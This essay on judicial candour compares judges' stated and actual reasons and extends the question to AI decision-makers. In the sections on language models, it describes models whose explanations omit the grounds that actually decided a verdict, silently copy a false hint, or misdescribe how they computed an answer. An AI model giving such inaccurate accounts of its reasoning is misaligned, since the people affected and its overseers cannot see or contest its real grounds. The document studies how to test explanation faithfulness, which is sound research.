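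Appeals also work as a safeguard for AI verdicts if a person with the authority to change the verdict reviews the case independently. A second copy of the same model is a weaker safeguard because it may share the first one's leaning. A model that gives its verdict before its reasons cannot drop a result it fails to justify, unless the operator lets it revise the verdict. A model that writes its reasons first could in principle reject a failing argument for the landlord and decide for the tenant.

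## The candour view: stated reasons must be the decider's own

The judge who awarded the duck to the shooter because she found the catcher insufferable could still write a sound opinion about wounded game. Defenders of judicial candour think the parties are also entitled to the judge's own reasons, though they differ on what this means. Some require only that the judge believe her stated reasons justify the verdict, while others want her to state the reasons she acted on. The duck judge did not act on the rule about wounded game, but she may well believe that it is the law and that the shooter should win under it.

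### Why judges should mean what they write

The law professor David Shapiro wrote the classic defence of judicial candour, *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). His main argument, as Fallon (2017) recounts it in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, is that people have an interest in not being lied to, especially when the speaker can use the power of the state against them. Fallon adds that citizens of a democracy regard officials as their servants, and that officials who lie to them treat them more like subjects.

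Judges also have less excuse than politicians for misleading the public. Krotoszynski (2022) points out that voters at least chose the politicians who mislead them, whereas American federal judges hold office for life and never face an election. Their published reasons are one of the few ways the public can hold them to account.

In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Schwartzman tries to derive the duty from the nature of judging, so that it doesn't depend on predictions about whether honesty has good effects. He starts from coercion. If the judge in Leeds had ordered the landlord to repay the £400, the state could have enforced the order, although the landlord had never chosen to go to court. Schwartzman thinks that anyone who uses such power over people owes them a justification they could in principle understand and accept, because failing to give one would not respect their ability to respond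 to reasons.

Next, he argues that the judge must publish her justification. She is fallible and can offer only reasons that seem good enough to her, so the people bound by her decision need a chance to examine those reasons and challenge any mistakes.

Finally, the judge must believe the reasons she publishes. The legal philosopher Martin Golding had written that a judge's insincerity would be unfortunate but irrelevant to whether her decision was justified. In reply to this justification view, Schwartzman concedes that a judge could justify a decision with reasons she does not believe. But he thinks that she is more likely to give good reasons if she believes them, and that insincere reasons prevent the public from debating the actual grounds of the decision.

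The point about likelihood is modest, since barristers regularly make excellent arguments they do not believe. The point about public debate is stronger, but it supports a more demanding duty than the one Schwartzman defends. He requires the judge to give at least one reason she believes is sufficient and none she believes is insufficient, but he does not require that any of these reasons moved her. Suppose the judge in Leeds knows she decided against the tenant out of irritation, but also believes the inventory was enough to justify the verdict. She meets Schwartzman's requirement by citing the inventory, and the public can then debate it without ever discussing her actual reason.

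The judge might breach the duty of candour as Shapiro describes it. He held that a judge must not write or sign anything she does not believe, and must not leave something out if she knows the omission will mislead. To show how a true statement can mislead, Schwartzman tells a story about St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He truthfully answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. Likewise, the inventory may justify the verdict, but "I find for the landlord because of the inventory" sounds like a statement about what decided the case. If readers take it that way, the judge has misled them. On the justification view, they should read it only as an argument, so part of the disagreement is over whether to read an opinion as an account of what decided the case.

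### The case for saying less

Scott Idleman, in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995), wanted judges to weigh candour against its effects on the courts. He thought unanimous opinions help the public to accept decisions, and that judges who wrote down everything relevant to a case would include insults about their colleagues. Schwartzman replies that nobody needs to defend a duty to disclose everything, and that an insult does nothing to justify a verdict. He also doubts the claim about unanimity. The US Supreme Court was unanimous in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held racially segregated public schools unconstitutional, yet southern states mounted massive resistance. It was bitterly divided in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which settled a presidential election, yet research published in 2007 found no lasting damage to its public support. These examples weaken Idleman's claim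 but don't refute it, because southern resistance to *Brown* might have been worse if a justice had dissented.

Courts may also have a practical motive for insincerity when they make rules for others. *Insincere Rules* points out that higher courts cannot review every decision by lower courts and officials. A court that wanted the police to release suspects within two days might therefore announce a one-day limit, expecting the police to exceed it somewhat.

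Lying is most sympathetic when a judge has to apply a deeply unjust law. She can apply it, openly refuse, resign, or pretend it requires something else. *The Limits of Judicial Fidelity to Law* (2015), a lecture on whether judges may secretly break the law for the sake of justice or good government, gives many historical examples, mostly from Britain. Shapiro and Schwartzman allow that a judge might be right to lie in extreme circumstances, but expect these to be very rare in a reasonably just society.

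A judge can sometimes avoid lying by giving no reasons, and this silence need not deceive anyone. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, whom Fallon cites, emphasises that American federal courts have no general duty to give reasons. The judge in Leeds, however, must give them.

### Judges who do not look too closely

In *Beyond Candor*, Altman (1990) reported that nearly all scholars wanted judges to discover and disclose their real reasons. He agreed that judges should not lie, but suggested that they might decide better if they did not examine their own motives too critically.

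He imagined two judges. Houdini tries to escape legal rules whenever he dislikes the result. Hapless believes, sometimes wrongly, that the law dictates his decisions. Because he believes this, he seldom asks what he would prefer and would feel uncomfortable if he caught himself ignoring a rule, so the law constrains him more than it otherwise would.

Altman used invented figures to explain the danger of correcting a judge who wrongly believes she is following the law. In the example, judges with different politics would agree on what the law requires in 70% of cases, but they believe the figure is 90%. In one case in five, then, a judge thinks she is following the law when her own values have decided the case. If she learns this, she may try harder to follow the law. But she may also conclude that manipulating the law is normal, and start doing it deliberately in the cases where the law is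 clear. She also can't easily correct her mistakes, since she probably can't tell which cases they are in.

Altman acknowledged that this argument stops working on judges who accept it. He compared them to parents who find the strength to lift a fallen tree off a child because they wrongly believe that the child is their daughter. Explaining to them why their mistake was useful would take away their strength. Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, asked whether Altman's theory contained "the seeds of its own rejection". Altman also admitted that he was relying on intuition about how many judges would turn cynical. Even if he was right about the danger, avoiding it would harm litigants, because the judge's values would continue to decide one case in five without anyone noticing.

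### A minimum and an ideal

Fallon thinks that much of the disagreement arises because people use "candour" both for a duty that every judge must meet and for an ideal that even excellent judges often miss. His minimum duty has three parts:

- A judge writing for herself must use only arguments that she believes are valid. If she writes or joins a majority opinion, it must contain arguments that she thinks are enough to support the result.
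- She must not deliberately mislead her readers, or write things that she knows are likely to mislead them.
- She must try conscientiously to make it clear to a reasonable reader how she could think her reasons legally adequate.

Fallon's clearest example of a judge failing to explain his vote is Justice Byron White in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989). White cast the deciding vote on whether Congress could let people sue states in federal court. He wrote that he agreed with another justice's conclusion on that question but not with much of the reasoning, and he gave no reasoning of his own.

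An ideally candid judge goes beyond the minimum. She investigates the arguments thoroughly, explains her choices in detail and discloses the moral and policy judgments that motivated her. Fallon does not generally include this last disclosure in the minimum, although a judge may have to make it to avoid misleading her readers. Like Shapiro, he thinks critics could always demand a deeper explanation, and he cites psychological work suggesting that people's wishes often unconsciously influence their reasoning.

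This is a realistic standard, but readers who trust a judge to meet the minimum can conclude only that she believes her argument is good enough. She might have reached the same decision without it.

### Several judges, one opinion

Now suppose the duck case reaches an appeal court, where all three judges favour the shooter. Judge J thinks two reasons would each be enough: the shooter had mortally wounded the bird, and the law should reward skilled hunting. He prefers the argument about skill because he would like the law to develop that way. His colleagues K and L accept only the argument about the wound, so J writes an opinion for all three that relies on the wound and never mentions skill.

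Schwartzman uses a similar case and finds nothing wrong with J's conduct. J believes the reason he gives, and he may compromise on a sufficient reason even if he thinks another is better. But if J had voted for the shooter solely because of the argument about skill, the opinion would give the real grounds for K's and L's votes but not for his, even though he believed everything in it.

Schwartzman is stricter if K writes the opinion and includes an argument that J thinks is wrong. J must then either ask her to remove it or decline to join that part. Fallon would let him sign as long as the rest of the opinion contained enough to support the result, because informed readers know that judges who join an opinion do not necessarily endorse every argument in it. Schwartzman's rule gives readers more information about each judge, while Fallon's produces fewer separate opinions, which makes it easier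 for lower courts to work out what the law is. Under either rule, if no sufficient reason is acceptable to a majority, the judges must explain their votes separately rather than pretend to have one.

A judge may also hide a ground to keep a majority together. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice William Brennan thought courts should judge sex discrimination by the same strict standard as race discrimination, but he could not find five votes for this. To win over two colleagues, he wrote an opinion that adopted an intermediate standard. He attributed the standard to earlier cases, though none had explicitly stated it, and did not describe it as a compromise.

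Fallon does not think Brennan breached his duty. Brennan believed that the law required a standard at least this strict, and informed readers know that judges describe precedents rather freely. But Fallon concedes that this defence is partly circular, since whether a statement misleads depends on what readers already expect. If judges regularly exaggerated what earlier cases decided, readers would learn to discount what they wrote, and the exaggeration would become acceptable. The defence is also weak for readers who don't know this convention. Brennan's opinion may have stated his legal grounds for striking down the beer law quite accurately, but it omitted an important reason why the Court adopted that standard, which was that he needed two more votes.

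Fallon is less forgiving of Justice Stanley Reed, who still thought the decision in *Brown* was wrong but joined the opinion solely to make it unanimous. Reed breached the minimum duty unless the case was exceptional enough to excuse him. The Court would have ruled the same way without him, so his signature misled the public about how many justices the argument had convinced, but not about the reasons for the ruling.

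### Sincere and mistaken

In one of Altman's examples, a man at a party tells his pregnant fourteen-year-old niece to help herself to a Martini at the bar. Prosecutors charge him with serving alcohol to two minors, the niece and the fetus. A judge who supports abortion rights acquits him of serving the fetus and thinks the case is easy. Altman considers it less clear, because the statute defines a minor as anyone under eighteen, and he suggests that the judge's views on abortion may have kept her from noticing the ambiguity.

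This judge is sincere but mistaken about her own grounds. She meets Schwartzman's requirement and Fallon's minimum, and Shapiro explicitly excluded self-deception from his inquiry. Yet her views on abortion were a ground for her decision that she left out of her stated reasons, and the prosecutors know no more about that ground than they would if she had lied.

She still differs somewhat from a liar in practice, because she thinks the statute is clear and a lawyer who showed her the ambiguity might change her mind. A judge who knew about the ambiguity and was hiding a motive would just look for a better argument. But the sincere judge's opinion would not mention abortion, so the lawyer would have to guess what to say to her.

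Fallon's ideal of searching inquiry might help more than a duty of sincerity. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway carriages and denied that segregation marked Black passengers as inferior. Fallon criticises the justices for not examining that claim closely enough, whatever they sincerely believed. A judge can examine her own argument without analysing her psychology. In the Martini case, she could ask whether she would find the statute equally clear if reading it that way harmed a cause she supported. Asking this seems less likely to turn her into Houdini than telling her that her values secretly decide a fifth of her cases.

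### Sincerity and accuracy in a language model

On Schwartzman's definition, a person speaks sincerely if she intends to say something and believes it. Someone who accidentally swaps two names in the heat of an argument is neither sincere nor insincere, because she did not intend to say what she said. Schwartzman was defining sincerity for people, but by the same definition, if a language model has no intentions when it writes, its explanations are neither sincere nor insincere, and it would be a mistake to call the false ones lies.

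Whether or not models have intentions, researchers can check the accuracy of their explanations, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one. For some purposes, accuracy is a better standard than sincerity. Schwartzman wanted the public to be able to criticise the actual grounds of a decision, and an accurate report makes that possible, while a sincere but mistaken one does not. However, an explanation must also give good reasons for the verdict. If a model correctly reported that it had found for the landlord because his statement came first in the file, the tenant would know why he had lost but would have no reason to accept the verdict.

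Accurate explanations do not remove the need for human sincerity either. A company misleads tenants, much as Shapiro said judges must not mislead people, if it presents its model's explanations as the basis of its decisions while knowing that they often omit important grounds. A judge who signs a verdict and reasons drafted by a model may believe that every reason is sufficient, and so meet Schwartzman's requirement, without knowing what led the model to favour the landlord. Unless someone has tested whether those reasons produced the verdict, she can promise the tenant only that she believes them.

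## How to show that a reason was operative

A researcher can use the counterfactual test to check whether a stated reason contributed to a verdict, by changing only the fact behind the reason. Lawyers already use a version of this in injury cases, the "but-for" test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Causation in the Law*. They ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted. Courts sometimes ask a similar question about officials who had both a good and a bad motive.

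With a language model, the test has four steps:

1. Fix the case file, the question and the model's settings.
2. Write a second version of the file that differs in one factor.
3. Have the model decide each version many times, because it picks its words partly at random and may decide the same file differently on different runs.
4. Reword the file without changing its meaning, run it again, and subtract the changes that the rewording causes.

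### A worked example

Suppose a landlord has lost the inventory for a flat, and the tenant writes a polite letter asking for his deposit back. A model finds for the tenant, and its explanation cites only the missing inventory. A researcher suspects that the tone of the letter also mattered, so she writes four versions of the file and runs each one 1,000 times. These are the tenant's win rates, in invented figures:

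| | Polite letter | Rude letter |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory missing | 90% | 50% |
| Inventory signed | 80% | 40% |

The missing inventory adds 10 percentage points to the tenant's chances and a polite letter adds 40, and neither effect depends on the other. The stated reason, the missing inventory, is therefore operative but weak, and the explanation omits a ground with four times the effect. If the landlord believed the explanation, he might spend a week searching for the inventory, and finding it would only reduce the tenant's chances from 90% to 80%.

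With 100 runs of each version, the gap between 90% and 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so part of it could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

Tone should not affect who pays for a carpet, but the researcher knows this from the law of deposits, not from the table.

### Subtracting the effect of rewording

The fourth step is easy to skip, which can produce a false alarm. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. That result could be mistaken for gender bias, but when they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

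Changing a fact in a text also changes its wording. A rude letter differs from a polite one in vocabulary and sentence structure as well as tone, and the model may be reacting to any of these. The researcher therefore needs to compare the rude letter with a polite paraphrase that differs from the original polite letter by about as much. The amount of rewording matters. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, a smaller model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%.

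In the deposit example, suppose that a heavily rewritten but still polite letter lowers the tenant's win rate by 5 points. That leaves about 35 of the 40 points attributable to tone. If an edit elsewhere in the file, as small as the inventory edit, lowers the win rate by 2 points, about 8 of the 10 points are attributable to the inventory. This subtraction is rough because rewording can push verdicts in either direction, so Yang and colleagues use statistical tests to check whether the intended change has a larger effect than the paraphrase.

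Rerunning the unchanged file is not an adequate substitute for testing paraphrases of it. Yang and colleagues found that an edit had more effect than chance variation between runs in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

A factor that fails this test may still have influence. Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning slightly, which makes the test too strict, and counting changed verdicts misses shifts too small to change a verdict. When the same researchers changed the gender in short biographies to female, one model's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" fell by about two-fifths. But the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that the swap changed under 1% more answers than a paraphrase did.

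### When either ground is enough

In the worked example, each factor has the same effect whatever the other one is. Other models might combine the two differently. Here are the tenant's win rates for two more invented models, one that finds for the landlord if he has a signed inventory or the tenant is rude, and one that does so only if both are true:

| | Either ground is enough | Both grounds are needed |
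|---|---|---|
| Signed, rude | 10% | 10% |
| Signed, polite | 10% | 90% |
| Missing, rude | 10% | 90% |
| Missing, polite | 90% | 90% |

Suppose the real case involves a signed inventory and a rude tenant. In the first column, neither making the letter polite nor removing the inventory changes anything on its own. A researcher who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither fact mattered. The outcome is overdetermined, so she has to make both changes to see the tenant's win rate rise to 90%.

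Lawyers know the problem from cases in which two fires join and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The but-for test implies that neither fire caused the damage, which courts have found absurd. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a repair in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states the test, an event caused a result if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without that event.

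The set does not have to include every fact of the case. For the model in the first column, a set containing the signed inventory and the ordinary background, but not the rude letter, is enough for the landlord to win. Without the inventory, the set would not be enough. The inventory is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the rudeness.

The test needs a definition of "sufficient". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) proposes that a set of factors is sufficient if it fixes the result whatever values the other factors take. A researcher can check this in a model by keeping the signed inventory in the file, varying everything else that might matter and seeing whether the landlord still wins. He will rarely win every time, because the model is partly random, so the researcher has to choose how often he must win, perhaps 90% of the time. *Introduction*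 (Wright, G'sell and Ferey, 2016), the opening article of a symposium on causation, notes that critics have questioned whether theories like NESS can handle chance.

The problem is harder when a second sufficient reason appears after the judge has decided. Suppose a judge firmly makes up her mind when the tenant swears at her, and only then does the landlord produce an inventory that would have persuaded her by itself. Removing either fact alone would still leave the verdict unchanged, but the inventory is inoperative. The NESS test gives the right answer here, because the inventory cannot be part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce a decision she had already made, just as a second fire cannot burn down a house that the first has destroyed. But applying the test requires knowing which ground came first, which win rates do not reveal. A researcher could ask for a provisional verdict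 before showing the inventory, though asking might itself change how the judge decides.

### When grounds work only together

In the second column of the table, removing either ground from the real case raises the tenant's win rate by 80 points, so the ordinary test detects both. It does not show how much each contributed. The two effects add up to 160 points, but removing both grounds together raises the win rate by only 80. Asking what share of the verdict was due to rudeness makes no more sense than asking what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

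A researcher can also miss such grounds by starting from the wrong case. If she tested tone only on files with no inventory, she would find no effect. To rule this out, she has to test every combination of factors, which takes four versions for two factors but 1,024 for ten.

### Edits that change the legal question

A researcher who removes the signed inventory must choose whether to supply no inventory, an unsigned one, or a signed one that records a stain. The last would practically decide the case for the tenant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same vagueness in the but-for test. If a defendant destroys a life preserver and a sailor drowns, the answer depends on whether we imagine the life preserver ready to use or already lost in heavy seas.

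Tone is not much easier to change. If the tenant's rude letter says "that stain was there and you know it", a courteous version might lose his firmest statement about the carpet. The model could then change its verdict because the evidence was weaker.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to medical exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers changed across six models. But their software also gave the patient an age of 45 unless the question began with another age, so a question about a newborn could open with a 45-year-old. They call their method a stress test rather than a clean intervention because some models may have been reacting to the contradiction. It would help to make the same change in several ways and see whether the effect persists. In a study of legal verdicts, it would also help to have a lawyer confirm that every version raises the same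 legal question.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) deliberately changes the legal question by keeping the facts of a case and replacing the statute or precedent with an unrelated one. An unchanged verdict raises the suspicion that the cited law did not affect it, although the facts might support the same verdict under both laws.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

These tests examine one ground at a time. Barez and colleagues propose four conditions that a chain of thought should meet as a whole. Causal relevance rules out inoperative reasons, and completeness rules out omitted grounds. The other two conditions are:

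- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning, and not on an ulterior motive or something else outside it.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or law.

They illustrate dependence with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 centimetres long. If the question includes a false hint that these lengths total 32, a model may work through the earlier steps correctly, then copy the 32 without mentioning the hint.

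The explanation in the worked example meets the relevance condition, though only by 10 points. It is also sound, since a landlord who cannot show the carpet's original condition has a weak claim. It fails completeness because it omits tone, and it largely fails dependence because tone had most of the effect.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, because a model may reason badly, but then call the four conditions jointly necessary. A model can report a bad reason accurately, so soundness is better understood as a test of whether the reasons are good.

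Overdetermination also makes relevance difficult to test. In an example Barez and colleagues give, a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working, and the model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12. They conclude that the step had little effect. But the model may have both used the step and recalled the answer, and when a researcher blocks one route inside a model, another can take over. Deleting a step can also make it seem more relevant than it was. The model would probably never have written the remaining text, and it may change its answer because that text is strange.

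Researchers have built automatic measures of faithfulness, some of which use edits like these. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested seven of them on two small models by altering what the models knew. One version of a model might believe that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both would deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each one's explanation would be false of the other. A good measure should favor the explanation that matches the model, but all seven often did no better than chance. One of them inserted random adjectives or adverbs into the question and, when the answer changed, checked whether the explanation mentioned them. That is much cruder than changing a relevant fact, so the result counts against automated shortcuts more than against carefully designed comparisons.

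### Rerunning a model

If the operator still has the model that decided the tenant's case, with the same settings, she can give it the altered file as often as she likes. She can't, though, change the file it had when it made the original decision, and nor can anyone else.

Even so, win rates may not show what would have happened on that one occasion. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes two ways of modelling a simple system that give identical answer rates. In one, changing the prompt would certainly have reversed a particular answer, and in the other it would certainly have left that answer unchanged. The two differ only in how they combine hidden random numbers with the prompt.

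Beckers thinks we shouldn't look for the answer in those numbers, which may depend on something as irrelevant as the time of day. He prefers to treat the model's choices as truly random. On this view, if the tenant had written rudely, he would have had a 50% chance of winning, which is the altered file's ordinary win rate, and there is no further fact about whether he would have won. Politeness raised his chances from 50% to 90%, but nobody can say that it won him the case. An operator who wants a definite answer can turn the randomness off, which makes the model give nearly the same reply to the same file every time.

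### Comparing groups of judges

Researchers usually give different versions of an invented case to different judges, because a judge who has heard a tenant swear at her cannot hear the case again as if he had been polite. They assign the versions at random so that the groups of judges are alike on average.

Suppose 100 judges read the file with the polite letter and 90 find for the tenant, while only 50 of another 100 do so after reading the rude one. Tone clearly influences judges as a group. If rudeness never helps a tenant, 50 of the 90 who found for the polite tenant would have found for him anyway, and the other 40 would have found against him had he been rude. But a few judges might admire bluntness. If the 10 who found against the polite tenant would have favoured a rude one, only 40 of the 90 would have found for him anyway, and tone decided the verdict for the other 50. So tone was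 decisive for between 44% and 56% of the 90. The experiment cannot show whether it was decisive for more than half, or for which judges.

Even a figure well above half might not prove much about one judge. Wright and colleagues report Wright and Ingeborg Puppe's argument that a statistical probability above 50% does not establish what caused a particular injury, and that a court should normally require concrete evidence about the case. By that standard, a tenant trying to show that he lost his deposit because of his manner would need evidence about his own judge, such as a remark she made at the hearing.

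## Unstated influences on judges

Most researchers who have compared groups of real judges in this way asked them only for a verdict. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, also asked for written reasons, so readers can compare what influenced the judges with what they wrote.

### Two generals, one appeal

Spamann and Klöhn recruited 31 US federal judges at a seminar at Harvard and gave them up to 55 minutes to decide a fictitious appeal, closely based on a real one, at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes in Bosnia. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group across the border, knowing it was attacking civilians, but he had not aimed his help at the crimes. The only question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires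 help "specifically directed" at a crime. The prosecution conceded that the general had to go free if it does.

The *Online Appendix* (2026) to the study reproduces the case file, which came in different versions. For some judges, the defendant was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret about the war was that more of Serbia's enemies had not been killed. For the others, it was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped run a reconciliation commission. A general's attitude after the war might affect his sentence, but it has no bearing on what counts as aiding and abetting.

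Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal. *Vasiljević* defined aiding and abetting as specifically directed help, which favoured the defence, and *Šainović* rejected that requirement. Neither decision settled the case. The definition in *Vasiljević* was a remark made in passing, and *Šainović* concerned an officer in the same army as the killers. The judges upheld these numbers of convictions:

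| | Precedent favours defence | Precedent favours prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković (hostile) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Horvat (regretful) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |

Overall, the judges upheld 87% of Vuković's convictions and 41% of Horvat's. The precedent made almost no difference. They upheld 64% of convictions when it favoured the defence and 61% when it favoured the prosecution. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

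These figures need correction. Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, since their reasons argue for the opposite verdict, and the table includes a 32nd judge who wrote only that there had not been enough time. With those three verdicts corrected and that judge left out, the judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 14 of 15 cases and Horvat's in 9 of 16. The gap shrinks to 37 percentage points. If the defendant made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 4% of the time. If hostility never helps a defendant, the switch from Horvat to Vuković decided about two in five of the verdicts against Vuković, though nobody can say which ones.

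It is also unclear what the judges were reacting to. The two generals differed in nationality, remorse and later career, and Horvat had worked with NATO. Some judges may have disliked Vuković's remark, and others may have remembered news reports about Serbian forces in the 1990s.

### What the judges wrote

Of the 29 judges who gave reasons, 20 discussed the precedent, and half of those followed it. All five of Vuković's judges who discussed *Šainović* followed it, and one called it "persuasive and authoritative". Only three of Horvat's six did, and one of the others thought there was enough disagreement to treat the question as open. When the precedent favoured Vuković, five of the six judges who discussed it declined to follow it, mostly saying that the passage was an aside or that the defence had taken it out of context. Llewellyn's list of opposing canons would lead a reader to expect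 something like this. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the realist suspicion that judges follow a precedent when they like the result.

Almost none of the judges mentioned the general's character. One alluded to Horvat's remorse in half a sentence, while upholding his conviction. The judges wrote instead about the statute, the precedent, the general's knowledge of the crimes and the danger of making it a crime to support an army at war. If the 37-point gap is real, the defendant's character influenced a good number of these judges without appearing in their stated reasons. The precedent may not have influenced some of the judges who cited it, but the experiment is too small to rule out that it had a moderate effect.

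The American judges' reasons averaged only 94 words, too few to list every influence. But a judge who was influenced by the defendant's character is unlikely to have left it out just to save space. She would have left it out because it is not a legal reason, or because she did not know it had influenced her.

The judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. In the Chinese version of the experiment, described in *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021), each judge ticked "affirm" or "reverse" and then gave reasons in a box underneath. This order makes it easy to rationalise a verdict but does not prove that the judges did so, because they knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves and may have been testing arguments as they read. To find out whether writing reasons affects the verdict, researchers need a second group of judges who write none.

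### Precedents that judges read but did not cite

A reason that judges leave out of their judgments can be a good legal one. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small number it has officially selected. In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. Liu and colleagues gave the case of the two generals to 48 judges from Zhejiang province and tracked which documents they opened. On average, the judges spent 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute.

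This version included a third, much stronger precedent, the tribunal's decision to acquit the real general on whom the case was based, with the names changed. Only 4 of the 10 judges given this precedent upheld the conviction, compared with 14 of 17 and 18 of 21 given the weaker ones. Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned their precedent, yet the pattern was much the same among the 34 who did not.

Ten judges is a very small sample, but an effect this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. In a real case, the losing side could not respond to a precedent that the judge had not mentioned.

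The experiments show that American and Chinese judges differ in what they write about precedent. About two-thirds of the Americans who gave reasons discussed a precedent that apparently had little effect on them. The experiments don't show that precedent influences Chinese judges more than American ones, because only the Chinese judges saw the strong precedent, and both groups treated the two weak ones almost identically.

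In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence verdicts, then examined how the judges justified verdicts influenced by such factors. The judges stretched or narrowed legal standards and concepts, and adjusted whether a law applied. They also found or denied that one event caused another or that somebody could have foreseen it, and they drew different conclusions from the same facts.

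A judge who disliked the tenant in Leeds could rule against him without writing anything unusual. She might find that the stain went beyond ordinary wear, that the tenant must have caused it, and that his account was unconvincing. Impartial judges make the same kinds of findings every day, so a reader couldn't tell from them that she was biased.

### How much sympathy matters

Judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about litigants. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports experiments with more than 1,800 American judges that tested whether they can. In one experiment, judges had to decide whether a man who pasted a fake visa into his own genuine passport had committed forgery under the statute. Some judges read that he was a father trying to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment, and others read that he was a killer working for a drug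 cartel. About three in five convicted the killer, but fewer than half convicted the father. The judges read short summaries instead of full case files and did not have to give reasons, so the experiment shows that sympathy can affect verdicts but not whether judges would have admitted it.

Larger tests using the two generals' cases found a much smaller gap than the American one. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction only nine percentage points more often than Horvat's, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The rate was six points lower with the strongest precedent for the defence than with the precedent for the prosecution, but this difference could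 also be due to chance. The judges upheld 81% of the convictions overall, which left limited room for either the defendant or the precedent to show an effect.

The American result was probably an overestimate. With about 16 judges for each general, only a gap of roughly 35 to 40 points is statistically significant. If the true effect were nine points, a study of that size would usually miss it, and an estimate that did reach significance would be about four times too large. American judges may also really differ from the others, but 31 of them are too few to tell.

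In another experiment, sympathy for a party had no detectable effect on judges' decisions. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident dispute. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether damages were capped. Half sat as judges in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a vaguer standard. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

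The judges followed Wyoming's clear rule about 77% of the time. Under the South Dakota standard, they reached the legally expected answer less than half the time. They did not favour the more sympathetic party, but many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. In a 2023 summary of the study, Spamann and Klerman describe this as some bias in favour of plaintiffs.

This counts against the idea that judges simply decide for whomever they like. But 61 judges are too few to rule out a nine-point effect, and a likeable motorist probably arouses weaker feelings than a general who wishes more people had died. Even without a sympathy effect, something other than the law influenced many of the verdicts.

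Political views seem to influence judges less than one might expect, at least in the laboratory. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested 253 sitting judges who were as divided as the general public over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana. Engel's survey of the experiments, *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022), reports that the judges' attitudes did not affect their rulings, whereas laypeople's did.

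But training does not always have this effect. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the case of the two generals to 91 students at elite American law schools, who responded to the precedent and not to the defendant. Eric Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, got a similar result from a language model. One possible explanation is that students expect to lose marks for ignoring a precedent, while experienced judges know they can easily avoid following a weak one.

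### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Judges in these experiments know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of what they decide. No appeal court will review their reasons, and they have no colleagues to persuade. They may also be working with unfamiliar law. One judge in the American study complained that the result "could have been completely different" with the usual time for review. Most of these differences suggest that judges would be more careful in real cases.

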